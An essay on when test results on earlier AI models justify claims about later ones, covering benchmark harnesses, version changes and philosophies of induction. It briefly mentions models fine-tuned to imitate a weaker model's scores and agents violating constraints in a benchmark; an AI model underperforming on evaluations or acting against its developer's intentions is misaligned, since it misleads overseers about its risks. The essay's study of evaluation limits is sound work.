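# When Test Results on Earlier AI Models Support Claims About Later Ones

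## What it means to carry a test result from one model to the next

Developers of large AI models test them before release and often use the results to draw conclusions about a later model that has been tested only in part or not at all. A typical argument is that the last model could not break into a company's network unaided and the new one is only slightly larger, so the new one cannot do it either.

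That sentence leaves out a good deal. "Could not" means that the model failed when particular people gave it the task with particular instructions and tools, and other people with other tools might have got it to succeed. "Slightly larger" compares the two models by size, though they may also differ in the data they were trained on and in how the developer modified them afterwards. "So" assumes that a small difference in size makes at most a small difference in ability at this task. That may be true, but the test did not establish it, and without it the evidence about the tested model does not support the claim about the untested one.

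Anthropic makes a more careful version of the argument in its *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5. (A system card is a developer's report of its tests of a new model.) Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than an existing model, Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model itself acts against its developer's intentions). Anthropic also tested Opus 5 directly and reported no new concerning alignment properties, so it did not rely on the comparison alone. The comparison is limited because a model that is less capable on average can still be more capable in the specific ability that matters.

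### What a score belongs to

An evaluation tests an AI model by giving it tasks under set conditions, recording what it does and scoring the results. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Evaluators may want to measure a capability, which is what a model can do when users or testers try to get it to do it, or a propensity, which is what it tends to do in given circumstances, whether or not anyone asks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes much the same distinction and notes that the European Union's AI Code of Practice suggests considering propensities as well as capabilities.

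Capabilities can't be observed directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (displaying it). A test records performance, so to learn about competence, testers have to get the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. This is called elicitation. Part of it is work on scaffolding, the software around a model that passes it the task, stores its notes, runs the tools it calls and returns the results for another round. Scaffolding used in an evaluation is often called a harness.

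A dispute in the summer of 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, shows how much the harness can matter. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output, when the company kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them.

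OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but the benchmark's organisers later also found a gap with a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves reasoning and condenses long records. Both scores are correct. The standard harness makes comparisons fair by giving every company's model the same minimal interface. The score from the other harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

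A score describes a model under a given elicitation, so anyone comparing two models has to hold the elicitation fixed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that press coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase but smaller than the press comparison suggested.

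### What changes between generations

"Model generation" is an informal term for the models a developer produces in one round of training and release. A new generation is usually trained with more computation, meaning more arithmetic done to learn from data. The data may also change, as may the algorithms, which determine how much a model learns from a given amount of computation. After the main training run, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions, use tools or refuse certain requests. The scaffolding around the model can also improve while the model itself stays the same.

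"Only slightly larger" covers just one item on this list. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, observe that dangerous capabilities could arise without more training computation, through better algorithms or improvements made after training. Researchers sometimes account for better algorithms by using effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for algorithmic progress. This helps them compare models from different dates, but two models with equal effective compute may still differ in how well they perform a particular task.

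A model can change while its name stays the same. In August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while the July versions kept running in other products under the same names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the versions by month and warns against directly comparing their scores with those in older system cards, because policies, graders and datasets also change. Outsiders may be unable to tell which version the published tests covered. *Silent Updates* (2026) offers developers a checklist for this problem: does the model card specify the exact version evaluated, can the public match the deployed version to a published safety evaluation, and does the developer repeat the evaluation after an update?

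### Why anyone extrapolates

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of systems that modify themselves, says that a property verified for one version needs reassessment when later versions inherit, combine or transform its changes. This is close to the strict view that nobody should carry results over at all.

Limited money and time make it hard to repeat every test on each new model. A run of ARC-AGI-3 on GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the harness and on how much reasoning the testers allowed. The twelve combinations that ARC Prize lists add up to roughly $358,000 for this one benchmark on one model. New models also come out quickly. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 are 24 days apart, and OpenAI's August card compares its new models with three versions of a single predecessor, GPT-5.5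 Instant.

Under that pressure, developers use one set of tests as evidence about several systems. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations on GPT-5's "pro" setting, which uses extra parallel computation for each answer, because it considered the results for the ordinary reasoning setting strong proxies. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi objected to an earlier case. As he reads it, OpenAI released a model with a system card that reported tests of a substantially weaker version. He quotes the defence that progress was too rapid for the card to keep up. Some developers' policies now specify when old tests may stand in for new ones.

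Even with more testing, developers would sometimes need to rely on results from earlier models, because they make some decisions before the new model exists. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommends that developers evaluate smaller models and extrapolate from them when deciding whether to train a larger one. Barnett and Thiergart worry that if a model might act against its developer's intentions, a test after training would come too late, because training the model and using it inside the company could already do the damage.

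### Four claims about an untested model

People who carry a result forward may be making any of four claims, and different evidence would refute each.

One claim is that the new model can do at least as much as the tested one did. If the tested model found a vulnerability, it can find vulnerabilities of that sort. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound and regard it as the firmest thing evaluations provide. For a successor, though, the claim is a prediction. Later training may have taught the new model to refuse, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* mentions abilities with U-shaped scaling, which get worse as models grow before they get better. Repeated failure under elicitation at least as good as the original would refute the claim, but a single failure would not, since the testers might have used a bad prompt.

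The opening example involves the reverse case, a claim that the new model can do at most this much. One success refutes that claim, but no number of failures proves it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes the usual point that a statement that a model cannot do something is only as good as the effort made to get the model to do it. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error) in one benchmark. With better scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A worse possibility is that training produced the low score, since researchers have fine-tuned models to imitate the scores of a weaker model.

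Testing a model at maximum reasoning effort is sensible, but it doesn't establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities, because other settings also affect the score. Developers sometimes describe tests as though they did establish one. OpenAI, for example, runs its capability assessments at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". In ARC Prize's results for Astra, however, changing the harness at maximum effort raised the score by 36 points. With no reasoning at all on the more favourable harness, the model scored 96.7%, well above its best score on the standard harness.

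An "at most" claim about a model that does not exist yet often rests on precursor capabilities, which are easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one. The argument is that if today's model lacks the easier skills, a somewhat stronger model will still lack the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart reply that the easier and dangerous skills might appear together, or so close together that the next scheduled test comes too late. In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), they grant that a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but they do not think anyone can currently justify that ordering rigorously.

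A claim that the new model will behave like the old one is about propensity, which can be hard to measure even in the tested model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a laboratory that runs AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, to test for a kind of harm with a true rate of one in 10,000. If no harmful output appears, the laboratory can claim only that the rate is below one in 174. With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, and 3/520 is roughly 1/173.

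There is also a structural reason why conclusions about behaviour do not follow from comparisons of ability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in psychological testing, which gives the probability of success on a task as

σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The probability that a model succeeds at a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the probability rises around that difficulty. More ability always raises the probability of success. For a propensity, the probability is the product of two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) and σ(a(u − θ)), rescaled to peak at 1. Here θ is the model's level of the propensity, and success is likely only when it lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Suppose a model prefers red to blue and has to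 pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight bias spoils the choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias does. Knowing that a new model is no more capable than the last one can therefore support a conclusion about what it will fail at, at least along a single scale of ability, but not about where its propensity lies relative to the two limits.

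A claim that two models behave alike is refuted if their rates of a behaviour in the same circumstances differ by more than chance would explain. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct fell in five of the successors and rose in four. Two of the rises, 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, were too large to attribute to sampling error.

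The choice of earlier model for the comparison also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier and that its alignment risk, though very low, was higher than for previous Sonnet models. These statements are compatible because the first compares Sonnet 5 with Anthropic's strongest models and the second compares it with earlier Sonnet models.

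The last claim is that performance has risen regularly with time or computation and that the next model will continue the trend. A result outside the forecast range refutes this claim, so a forecast without a stated range is very hard to refute. According to *Declare and Justify*, the forecaster has to track every relevant factor that will change between existing and future models, and know accurately enough how those factors turn into capabilities. There may also be few model generations on which to build a track record. Some abilities emerge only at larger scale, so a trend line through the smaller models doesn't reveal them.

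### Warrant, and what Hume leaves open

All four claims are inductive inferences, which go from observed cases to unobserved ones or to a general law. The warrant of an inference is what justifies it, whether or not its conclusion turns out to be true. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, explain that a correct prediction can rest on inadequate grounds and that an unlikely outcome can follow a well-grounded forecast. A laboratory that declares its new model harmless because the model's name has hardly changed has no warrant for that claim, even if the claim turns out to be right.

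*The Problem of Induction*, by Henderson, reconstructs David Hume's 1739 argument about whether induction is justified. Bread has always nourished people, so they expect the next loaf to do so. This inference seems to presuppose that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, a premise now called the Uniformity Principle. Hume argued that pure reasoning cannot establish the principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Arguing for it from experience would be circular, since any argument from past experience to future cases already assumes it. He concluded that people form such expectations through custom, a habit of the mind, rather than through reason.

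Philosophers still disagree about whether Hume's argument can be answered. The argument is of limited use in interpreting AI tests, because it applies equally to every induction. It counts as much against the belief that an existing model will work the same way tomorrow as against the belief that next year's model will resemble it. Hearing that two forecasts are both unjustified doesn't help a regulator choose between them. The practical question is which inductions are better supported than others, and by what.

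In machine learning, the same test results can support one prediction better than another. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, hold that a benchmark score supports a wider conclusion only with added assumptions, and that the conclusion is as strong as the evidence for those assumptions. They discuss ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. When other researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The original results would therefore have led to a correct prediction about the ranking but a wrong one about the scores, even though both predictions could rest on the same rule, that what held on the first set will hold on the second. One could look for a better rule that applies to any subject, but Nelson Goodman's riddle about which regularities to project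 makes that harder than it sounds. Another option is to look for a warranting fact, which here would be a fact about image classifiers that makes their ranking more stable than their scores.

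## Formal schemes: rules of induction meant to hold in every domain

A formal scheme is a rule of inductive inference meant to apply to any subject, whether loaves, emeralds or language models. It uses only the form of the evidence, such as how many cases had each outcome. If such a rule works, an evaluator can justify a claim about an untested model by calculating from the results on earlier models.

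### Enumerative induction and Goodman's riddle

The simplest scheme is enumerative induction. In its usual form, we observe that several Fs are all G and infer that all Fs are G. In a more cautious version, we infer only that the next F will be G. For example, if every model so far has failed a task, we infer that the next one will fail it too.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this rule supports contradictory predictions. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and every one is also grue. By the same rule, an emerald first examined after t will be green and will also be grue, which would make it blue.

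An equivalent for models is easy to build. Suppose twelve generations of a model have tried a dangerous task and failed. Say that a model "fails until the thirteenth generation" if it is from one of the first twelve generations and fails, or from a later generation and succeeds. All twelve tested models fit this description and plain "fails" equally well. If we project "fails", we predict that the thirteenth model will fail, but if we project the longer description, we predict that it will succeed.

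The longer description mentions a particular generation, but Goodman argued that whether this makes it artificial depends on the words one starts with. A speaker might have learned only that description and its mirror image, "succeeds until the thirteenth generation", which applies to early models that succeed and later ones that fail. This speaker would have to define "fails" by switching from one term to the other at generation thirteen, so "fails" would look like the artificial word. Goodman's solution was to prefer entrenched predicates, meaning those that people have often projected successfully in the past. Whether a predicate is entrenched depends on the history of its use, which is not part of the argument's form.

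Entrenchment helps less with models than with emeralds. Nobody has a reason to expect emeralds to change colour on a certain date, but models improve, so there are good reasons to expect a line of them to fail for several generations and then succeed. Expecting a change is therefore sensible, and only the number thirteen in the odd description is arbitrary.

The riddle also affects what a score is evidence of. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, considers a model that does well on a set of legal questions. Its success may show general legal reasoning, an ability to answer legal questions from supplied text, or an ability to recognise patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the test results, but they lead to different predictions about a request that needs live research and a cited memo. Adding more questions of the same narrow kind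 may not show which description is correct.

Goodman constructed a similar example by changing the subject of the sentence. Chow quotes his definition of "emerose", a word for emeralds examined before t and roses examined later. Finding that emeroses examined before t are green is no guide to the colour of those examined later, because those are roses. A product name can mislead in the same way when a developer moves it from one version of a model to another, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

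So enumerative induction needs someone to choose the description to project, and the rule gives no help with the choice.

### Exchangeability and the rule of succession

Probability theory makes the missing choice more precise. In Bayesian updating, a person gives each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h) and revises it after seeing evidence e by Bayes's theorem:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

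The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* illustrates Bayes's theorem with a factory where three machines make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, of which 4%, 2% and 4% are faulty. The biggest machine makes half of all items, so the prior probability that an item came from it is 50%. If the item is faulty, the probability rises to 60%. The priors in this example come from production records, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a new model can do something dangerous has no such records.

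A natural starting assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of observations doesn't affect their probability. If three models take a test and exactly one passes, the first, second and third must be equally likely to be the one that passed. Exchangeable results need not be independent, so someone who has seen several passes may reasonably expect more.

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that anyone who judges an endless sequence of such results exchangeable must reason as if each came from tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Past results matter because they are evidence about the bias. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) explains that, after enough results, such a person will expect future frequencies close to the observed ones, more or less whatever they believed at the start. Zabell regards this as a real but conditional answer to Hume. Anyone who judges past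 and future results exchangeable must, to be consistent, expect them to resemble each other.

Zabell also connects exchangeability to Goodman. Calling outcomes exchangeable under a description is a mathematical way of saying that the description is suitable for projecting from observed cases to new ones. If "fails" is exchangeable across generations, "fails until the thirteenth generation" generally is not, and the evaluator has to decide which description to treat as exchangeable.

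Exchangeability alone does not produce a number. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace got one by adding a further assumption, that every value of the unknown chance of success, p, is equally likely beforehand. Suppose there have been s successes in n trials. For a given p, the probability of that exact record is p^s(1 − p)^(n−s). Averaging over all values of p gives the probability of the record, and doing the same with one more success on the end gives the probability of the record followed by a success. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the ratio of the two:

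∫ p^(s+1)(1 − p)^(n−s) dp ÷ ∫ p^s(1 − p)^(n−s) dp,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A standard result says that ∫ p^a(1 − p)^b dp = a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. Substituting it gives

[(s + 1)! (n − s)!/(n + 2)!] ÷ [s! (n − s)!/(n + 1)!] = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which Laplace applied to the sunrise. Counting 1,826,213 days in five thousand years, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one, and later writers mocked him. Zabell points out that they usually left out his next remark, that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Laplace meant the calculation for a person who knows only the count, but the philosopher of science Norton notes that Laplace also had to assume that the sunrises are probabilistically independent events.

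Critics of the rule have mostly attacked its assumption that all values of p are equally likely. This assumption implies that the chance of success before any test is 1/2, which is a strange thing to believe about a small early model and a task that no model has ever done. The rule also has a consequence for general laws that *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) describes as apparently counterintuitive. If the first n cases have all gone one way, the probability that all of the first N will do so is (n + 1)/(N + 1). After twelve failures, the probability that the first hundred generations will all fail is 13/101, or about 13%, and the probability that every future generation will fail is zero.

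In 1919 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed fixing this by setting aside some prior probability for the hypothesis that p is exactly 0 or exactly 1. If an evaluator starts out 50% confident that models of this kind can never do the task and spreads the other 50% evenly over all values of p, twelve failures raise that confidence to 13/14. The next model's chance of success is then 1/14 × 1/14, or about 0.5%. Laplace's prior gives 1/14, or about 7%, on the same record.

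A general formula in de Finetti (1937), *La prévision*, which Zabell reproduces, shows where the difference comes from. Let w₀ be the prior probability that none of thirteen models succeeds, and w₁ the prior probability that exactly one does. By exchangeability, the lone success is equally likely to fall on any of the thirteen, so it falls on the last with probability w₁/13. After twelve failures, the chance that the thirteenth succeeds is therefore

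(w₁/13) ÷ (w₁/13 + w₀) = w₁/(w₁ + 13w₀).

If w₁ and w₀ are equal, this is 1/14. If the evaluator thought one success ten times less likely than none, it is under 1%. The test results do not settle that ratio, so the evaluator has to bring it. (Conservative Bayesian methods, which engineers use for safety-critical software, reduce the burden by taking the worst prior consistent with a few stated beliefs.)

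### Twelve failures in a row

The weakness of exchangeability is clearest when models improve. Suppose twelve successive models from one developer each attempt a dangerous task once, and all fail. With s = 0 and n = 12, the rule of succession gives the thirteenth model a 1/14 chance of success. It gives the fifteenth the same chance if the thirteenth and fourteenth are still untested, because under exchangeability a model's place in the sequence makes no difference. But if someone applies the rule to the description "fails before the thirteenth generation and succeeds from then on", all twelve models fit it, so the same formula gives the thirteenth a 13/14 chance of fitting it too, which means a 93% chance of succeeding at the dangerous task.

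Now suppose that each model is somewhat more capable than the last. Let x be a model's capability minus the difficulty of the task, and let its chance of success be 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the same S-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for ability. The value of x is −7.5 for the first model and rises by 0.5 each generation to −2 for the twelfth. The first model's chance of success is then about 0.06%, the sixth's 0.7% and the twelfth's 12%. Multiplying the twelve chances of failure gives a chance of about 72% that all twelve models fail. Yet the thirteenth model has an 18% chance of success, and the fifteenth has 38%.

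The table compares these forecasts with a third hypothesis, on which the models make no progress and x stays at −7.5.

| | Rule of succession | Steady progress | No progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the twelve failures | 8% | 72% | 99% |
| Thirteenth model succeeds | 7% | 18% | 0.06% |
| Fifteenth model succeeds | 7% | 38% | 0.06% |
| At least one of the next three succeeds | 19% | 63% | 0.2% |

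The steady-progress model makes the record nine times as probable as Laplace's assumptions do, but that is not a good reason to prefer it, because its starting point and step size are invented and the no-progress hypothesis fits the record better still. It is more useful to compare the probabilities that progress and no progress give the record, which are 72% and 99%. These are close enough that an evaluator who began with even odds between the two would still put 42% on progress after twelve failures. That evaluator would give the thirteenth model about an 8% chance of success, which is almost the same as Laplace's rule by coincidence, and the fifteenth about 16%.

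When every model scores zero on a task, the scores give very little information about how far the models are from succeeding or whether that gap is closing. To find out, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as scores on easier versions of the task, partial progress through its steps, or a scaling law, which relates training resources to performance.

Exchangeability rules that kind of evidence out from the start. If only one of the twelve models succeeds, the steady-progress model makes the success about 245 times more likely to belong to the twelfth than to the first, while exchangeability makes the two equally likely. If nine models fail and then three succeed, the rule of succession gives the next model a 4/14, or 29%, chance of success. It would give the same chance if the three successes had come first. Most people would conclude from the first order that the model line had learned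 the task, and from the second that it had lost the ability, perhaps because the developer trained it to refuse.

In the original example all twelve results are the same, so reordering them changes nothing. But exchangeability also discards the fact that the thirteenth model comes after the twelfth and is probably more capable. An evaluator can account for this by treating only models of equal capability as exchangeable, but then needs a way to measure capability. The logistic formula doesn't provide one. It also requires values for the task's difficulty and the rate of improvement, and twelve failures don't determine either.

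### Borrowing evidence from other model families

Results from other developers' models may help fill in the missing numbers. A hierarchical Bayesian model assumes that each family of AI models has its own success rate and that these rates are drawn from a common distribution. Evidence about one family then shifts the estimates for the others, but by less than it shifts the estimate for that family. Statisticians call this partial pooling, a compromise between estimating each family separately, which wastes information, and combining all the results, which ignores differences between families.

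In one simple version, the estimate for a family with s successes in n tests is

(s + km)/(n + k),

where m is the average success rate across families and k measures how alike the families are. The formula works as if the evaluator had added k imaginary tests with the average result. Laplace's rule is the special case with m = 1/2 and k = 2.

Suppose families succeed at a task 20% of the time on average, and a new family has failed all twelve of its tests. If families differ widely, k might be 2, and the estimate for the new family is 0.4/14, or about 3%. If they are moderately alike, with k = 8, the estimate is 8%. If they are very alike, with k = 48, the twelve failures look mostly like bad luck and the estimate is 16%.

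A full hierarchical model estimates m and k from the data, but both need priors. These priors hardly matter in the usual textbook cases, which involve hundreds of schools or hospitals. With only four or five model families, the data reveal little about how much families vary, so the prior on k can largely determine the result. The method also assumes that the new family is exchangeable with the others, which is doubtful if its developer trained it in an unusual way. If several families learned from the same data or from each other's outputs, they also count as fewer independent cases.

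This version still ignores the order of models within a family. A better one gives each family its own starting level and rate of improvement, and pools the rates. Families that have already gone from failing a task to passing it could then supply the step of 0.5 that the twelve failures could not. An evaluator who uses this version assumes that developers' rates of progress are alike, instead of assuming that successive models are alike. The new assumption is more believable, but its truth depends on how developers train models, which the pooling formula cannot establish.

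### Moving a causal result to a different model

Pooling treats differences between models as random variation. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability for cases where an investigator knows something about the differences. As Reynolds describes it, the theory establishes when experiments in one setting, together with observations in a new one, are enough to determine a causal relation there.

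The investigator begins with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. A selection diagram adds a square pointing at each variable whose mechanism or distribution may differ between the two settings. An investigator who leaves the square off a variable is claiming that the variable responds to its causes in the same way in both settings.

Take a test of whether a model can break into a program when testers give it a hacking tool. Let x stand for having the tool, y for a successful break-in, and z for whether the model already knows about the flaw in the program. Both the tool and the knowledge affect success. The new model has read more, so the investigator draws a square pointing at z, and draws none at y. On those assumptions the result carries over by the formula

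P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), summing over the values of z.

P refers to the tested model and P* to the new one. The notation do(x) means that the testers set x themselves rather than just observing it.

Suppose the tested model, with the tool, breaks into 60% of the programs whose flaw it can recall and 5% of the others. It can recall the flaw in 20% of programs, so its overall rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%. On a written quiz, the new model recalls the flaw in 50% of programs. Before the new model has attacked any program, the formula predicts that its rate will be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5% = 32.5%.

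This kind of argument is attractive for safety testing because it replaces a dangerous test with a cheap and harmless one. But it depends entirely on the assumption that no square belongs at y. If the new model is also better at writing attack code, its rates might be 80% and 10%, and its true overall rate would be 45%, but the formula would still return 32.5%. An investigator who suspected such an improvement would have to draw a square at y. The theory would then correctly rule out the transfer, since earlier experiments cannot show how a changed mechanism behaves. But the theory can't supply the diagram. Training changes almost everything at once between two generations of a language model, so leaving out any square is hard to defend.

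### What formal schemes are good for

All these schemes leave important inputs to the user, but they help keep a person's probabilities coherent, meaning consistent with one another, which informal judgement often fails to do. Suppose an evaluator gives each of the next two models a 5% chance of succeeding at a task but puts the chance that at least one of them succeeds at 20%, when it can be at most 10%. Someone could exploit the mistake by selling the evaluator a $100 bet on "at least one" for $20 and buying $100 bets on the individual models from the evaluator for $5 each. The evaluator loses at least $10 whatever happens. Mistakes like this are easy to make when different teams write different parts of a risk report. Coherence is a weak requirement, though, because a person can be coherent while giving the thirteenth model an 18% chance or a 0.06% chance.

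Formal schemes also make it easier to see where people disagree. If a forecast of 7% comes from the rule of succession, a critic can object that successive models are not exchangeable, and both sides can then discuss whether they are. It is harder to find a specific assumption to dispute in "The earlier models all failed, so we think the risk is low." Zabell cites a remark by the statistician R. A. Fisher that the rule follows mathematically from its assumptions, so that an application can be wrong only where the assumptions don't hold. Norton takes the need for such assumptions as a reason to give up on universal rules, and Bayesians reply that facts about the domain can enter through the priors.

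People can also measure how accurate numerical forecasts are. If the thirteenth model succeeds, that counts more against the 7% forecast than the 18% one, though a single result cannot decide between them. Over fifty comparable forecasts, the difference would be clear, because events with a 7% chance should happen three or four times and events with an 18% chance about nine times. Someone still has to decide which forecasts are comparable, which is another judgement of exchangeability.

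## The material theory of induction and its critics

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) argues that "all induction is local," meaning that facts about a subject justify the inductions people make in it, and that no rule justifies inductions in every subject.

Norton begins with two inferences of the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Chemists rely on the first inference after measuring only a few samples, but the second is poor. John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who could explain such differences would have solved the problem of induction. Norton explains this one by pointing out that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature.

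The warranting fact (Norton's 2003 term was "material postulate") is that elements are generally uniform. It justifies the inference even if the chemist has never thought about it, much as people can argue validly without having studied logic. It also determines how strong the inference is. Norton includes the word "generally" because sulphur has several solid forms with different melting points.

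A sample can support an induction about one of its properties but not another. Norton's book *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) opens with Marie Curie, who had a tiny amount of radium chloride and inferred that all radium chloride forms crystals like those of barium chloride. Her sample was also in Paris, as Norton points out in *Author's responses* (2020), but she had no reason to infer that all radium chloride is in Paris. Her inference about crystals was warranted because each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic crystal form, and no such fact holds for location. After a critic objected to his account, Norton restricted Curie's conclusion to samples prepared under comparable conditions, since impurities or the speed of evaporation might change the crystals. Test results for AI models need a similar restriction, because a score depends on how the model's behavior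 is elicited.

Developers sometimes keep a model family's name while changing the model, so an evaluator can ask whether the name is more like "bismuth", which refers to a single element, or "wax", which covers substances with different melting points.

### Why Norton rejects universal rules

A defender of enumerative induction might, for instance, restrict the rule to uniform groups. Norton asks what "uniform" means. Samples of bismuth differ in shape and location, so they are not uniform in every respect, and saying which respects matter requires facts about bismuth. If "uniform" just means that the induction works, the condition is circular. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine proposed limiting the rule to natural kinds, meaning real groupings such as the elements. But scientists identify natural kinds using their current theories, so this condition also relies on local facts.

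Norton finds the same dependence in other well-known rules, such as choosing the simplest curve that fits the data. If a straight line and a quadratic fit equally well, most people choose the line, but whether a relation is a straight line depends on which variables one plots. The curve y = x² becomes a straight line when one plots y against x². For data about growth, scientists would prefer an exponential curve to a fifth-degree polynomial that fits as well because of what they know about growth, even though the exponential has infinitely many terms when written as a power series. Anyone who draws a straight trend line through AI scores also relies on a choice of axes.

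Another rule is to infer the best explanation of the evidence. Two people can apply this rule to the same evidence and reach different conclusions because they disagree about the facts. If a controlled study found that prayer healed patients, a theist might accept divine intervention as the best explanation, while an atheist would suspect a flaw in the study.

A survey of failed rules doesn't show that every universal rule must fail, and drawing that conclusion from it would itself be an induction. Norton's replies to his critics contain a more general argument, which I think is better described as an argument about what any rule presupposes. The conclusion of an induction goes beyond its premises, so whether it tends to be true depends on facts about the world.

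The philosopher Alan Baker suggests keeping the familiar rules as defaults with exceptions, just as people expect lightning to strike the tallest object. Norton replies that a default is reasonable only if it is usually right. The rule "All observed Fs have been G, so the next F will be G" is wrong for most choices of F and G. It looks reliable in the example of green emeralds because someone has already chosen a suitable pair.

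### Investigating the fact instead of the rule

Norton therefore advises reducing the risk of error by investigating the particular facts an induction depends on. If the risk lay in a general rule instead, reducing it would mean judging how reliable the rule is across all subjects, which nobody knows how to do. Before chemists worked out which substances were elements and compounds, in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, they could hardly tell which properties all samples of a substance would share. Afterwards they could often generalise from a few samples because they knew more chemistry, though their rules of inference were the same.

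Sometimes the facts are strong enough to turn the induction into a deduction. Isaac Newton considered planets on nearly circular orbits, attracted to the sun by a force proportional to 1/rⁿ, where r is the distance. Between its nearest and farthest points from the sun, such a planet travels through an angle of

180° / √(3 − n).

If n = 2, the angle is exactly 180° and the long axis of the orbit stays still. If n were 2.1, the angle would be about 190° and the axis would turn by about 19.5° on every orbit. Astronomers saw the axes stay almost fixed, so n had to be 2. Newton could still have been wrong, but only if the laws of motion were wrong or the force did not follow a power of the distance. He could look for evidence about both.

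An evaluator can likewise replace "The new model is probably like the old one," which is hard to check, with "The developer trained both models on the same data by the same method." An auditor with access to the training records could find the second claim to be false.

### Whether facts can support one another

One objection is that people learn warranting facts by induction too, so each one needs a further warranting fact. In 2003 Norton answered that scientists routinely justify facts by other facts, and that the chain of justification might end in brute facts of experience.

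Norton reports in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that two philosophers found this inadequate. John Worrall objected that brute facts are presumably about particular things, but the chain needs general claims at some point, so someone must make a first generalisation without a warrant. Thomas Kelly asked readers to imagine the moment before anyone had learned anything by induction. People would then know only what they had observed and what follows deductively from it, which doesn't seem to include any fact that could warrant a first induction.

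Norton replies to Kelly that investigators can assume the warranting fact as a hypothesis and draw the inference provisionally. They must later find support for the assumption or give up the inference.

Norton rejects Worrall's claim that support always runs from more general facts to less general ones. Physicists reject perpetual-motion machines because energy is conserved, but their evidence for that law comes from many separate inquiries, including James Joule's measurements of the heat produced by mechanical work and Michael Faraday's research in electrochemistry. Albert Einstein's equation E = mc² then connected conservation of energy with conservation of mass, so evidence for either law now supports the other.

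*The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* compares this arrangement to a sculpture of six rods joined only by taut cords. The cords hold each rod in place, so the sculpture stands even though no rod touches another and it looks as if it should collapse.

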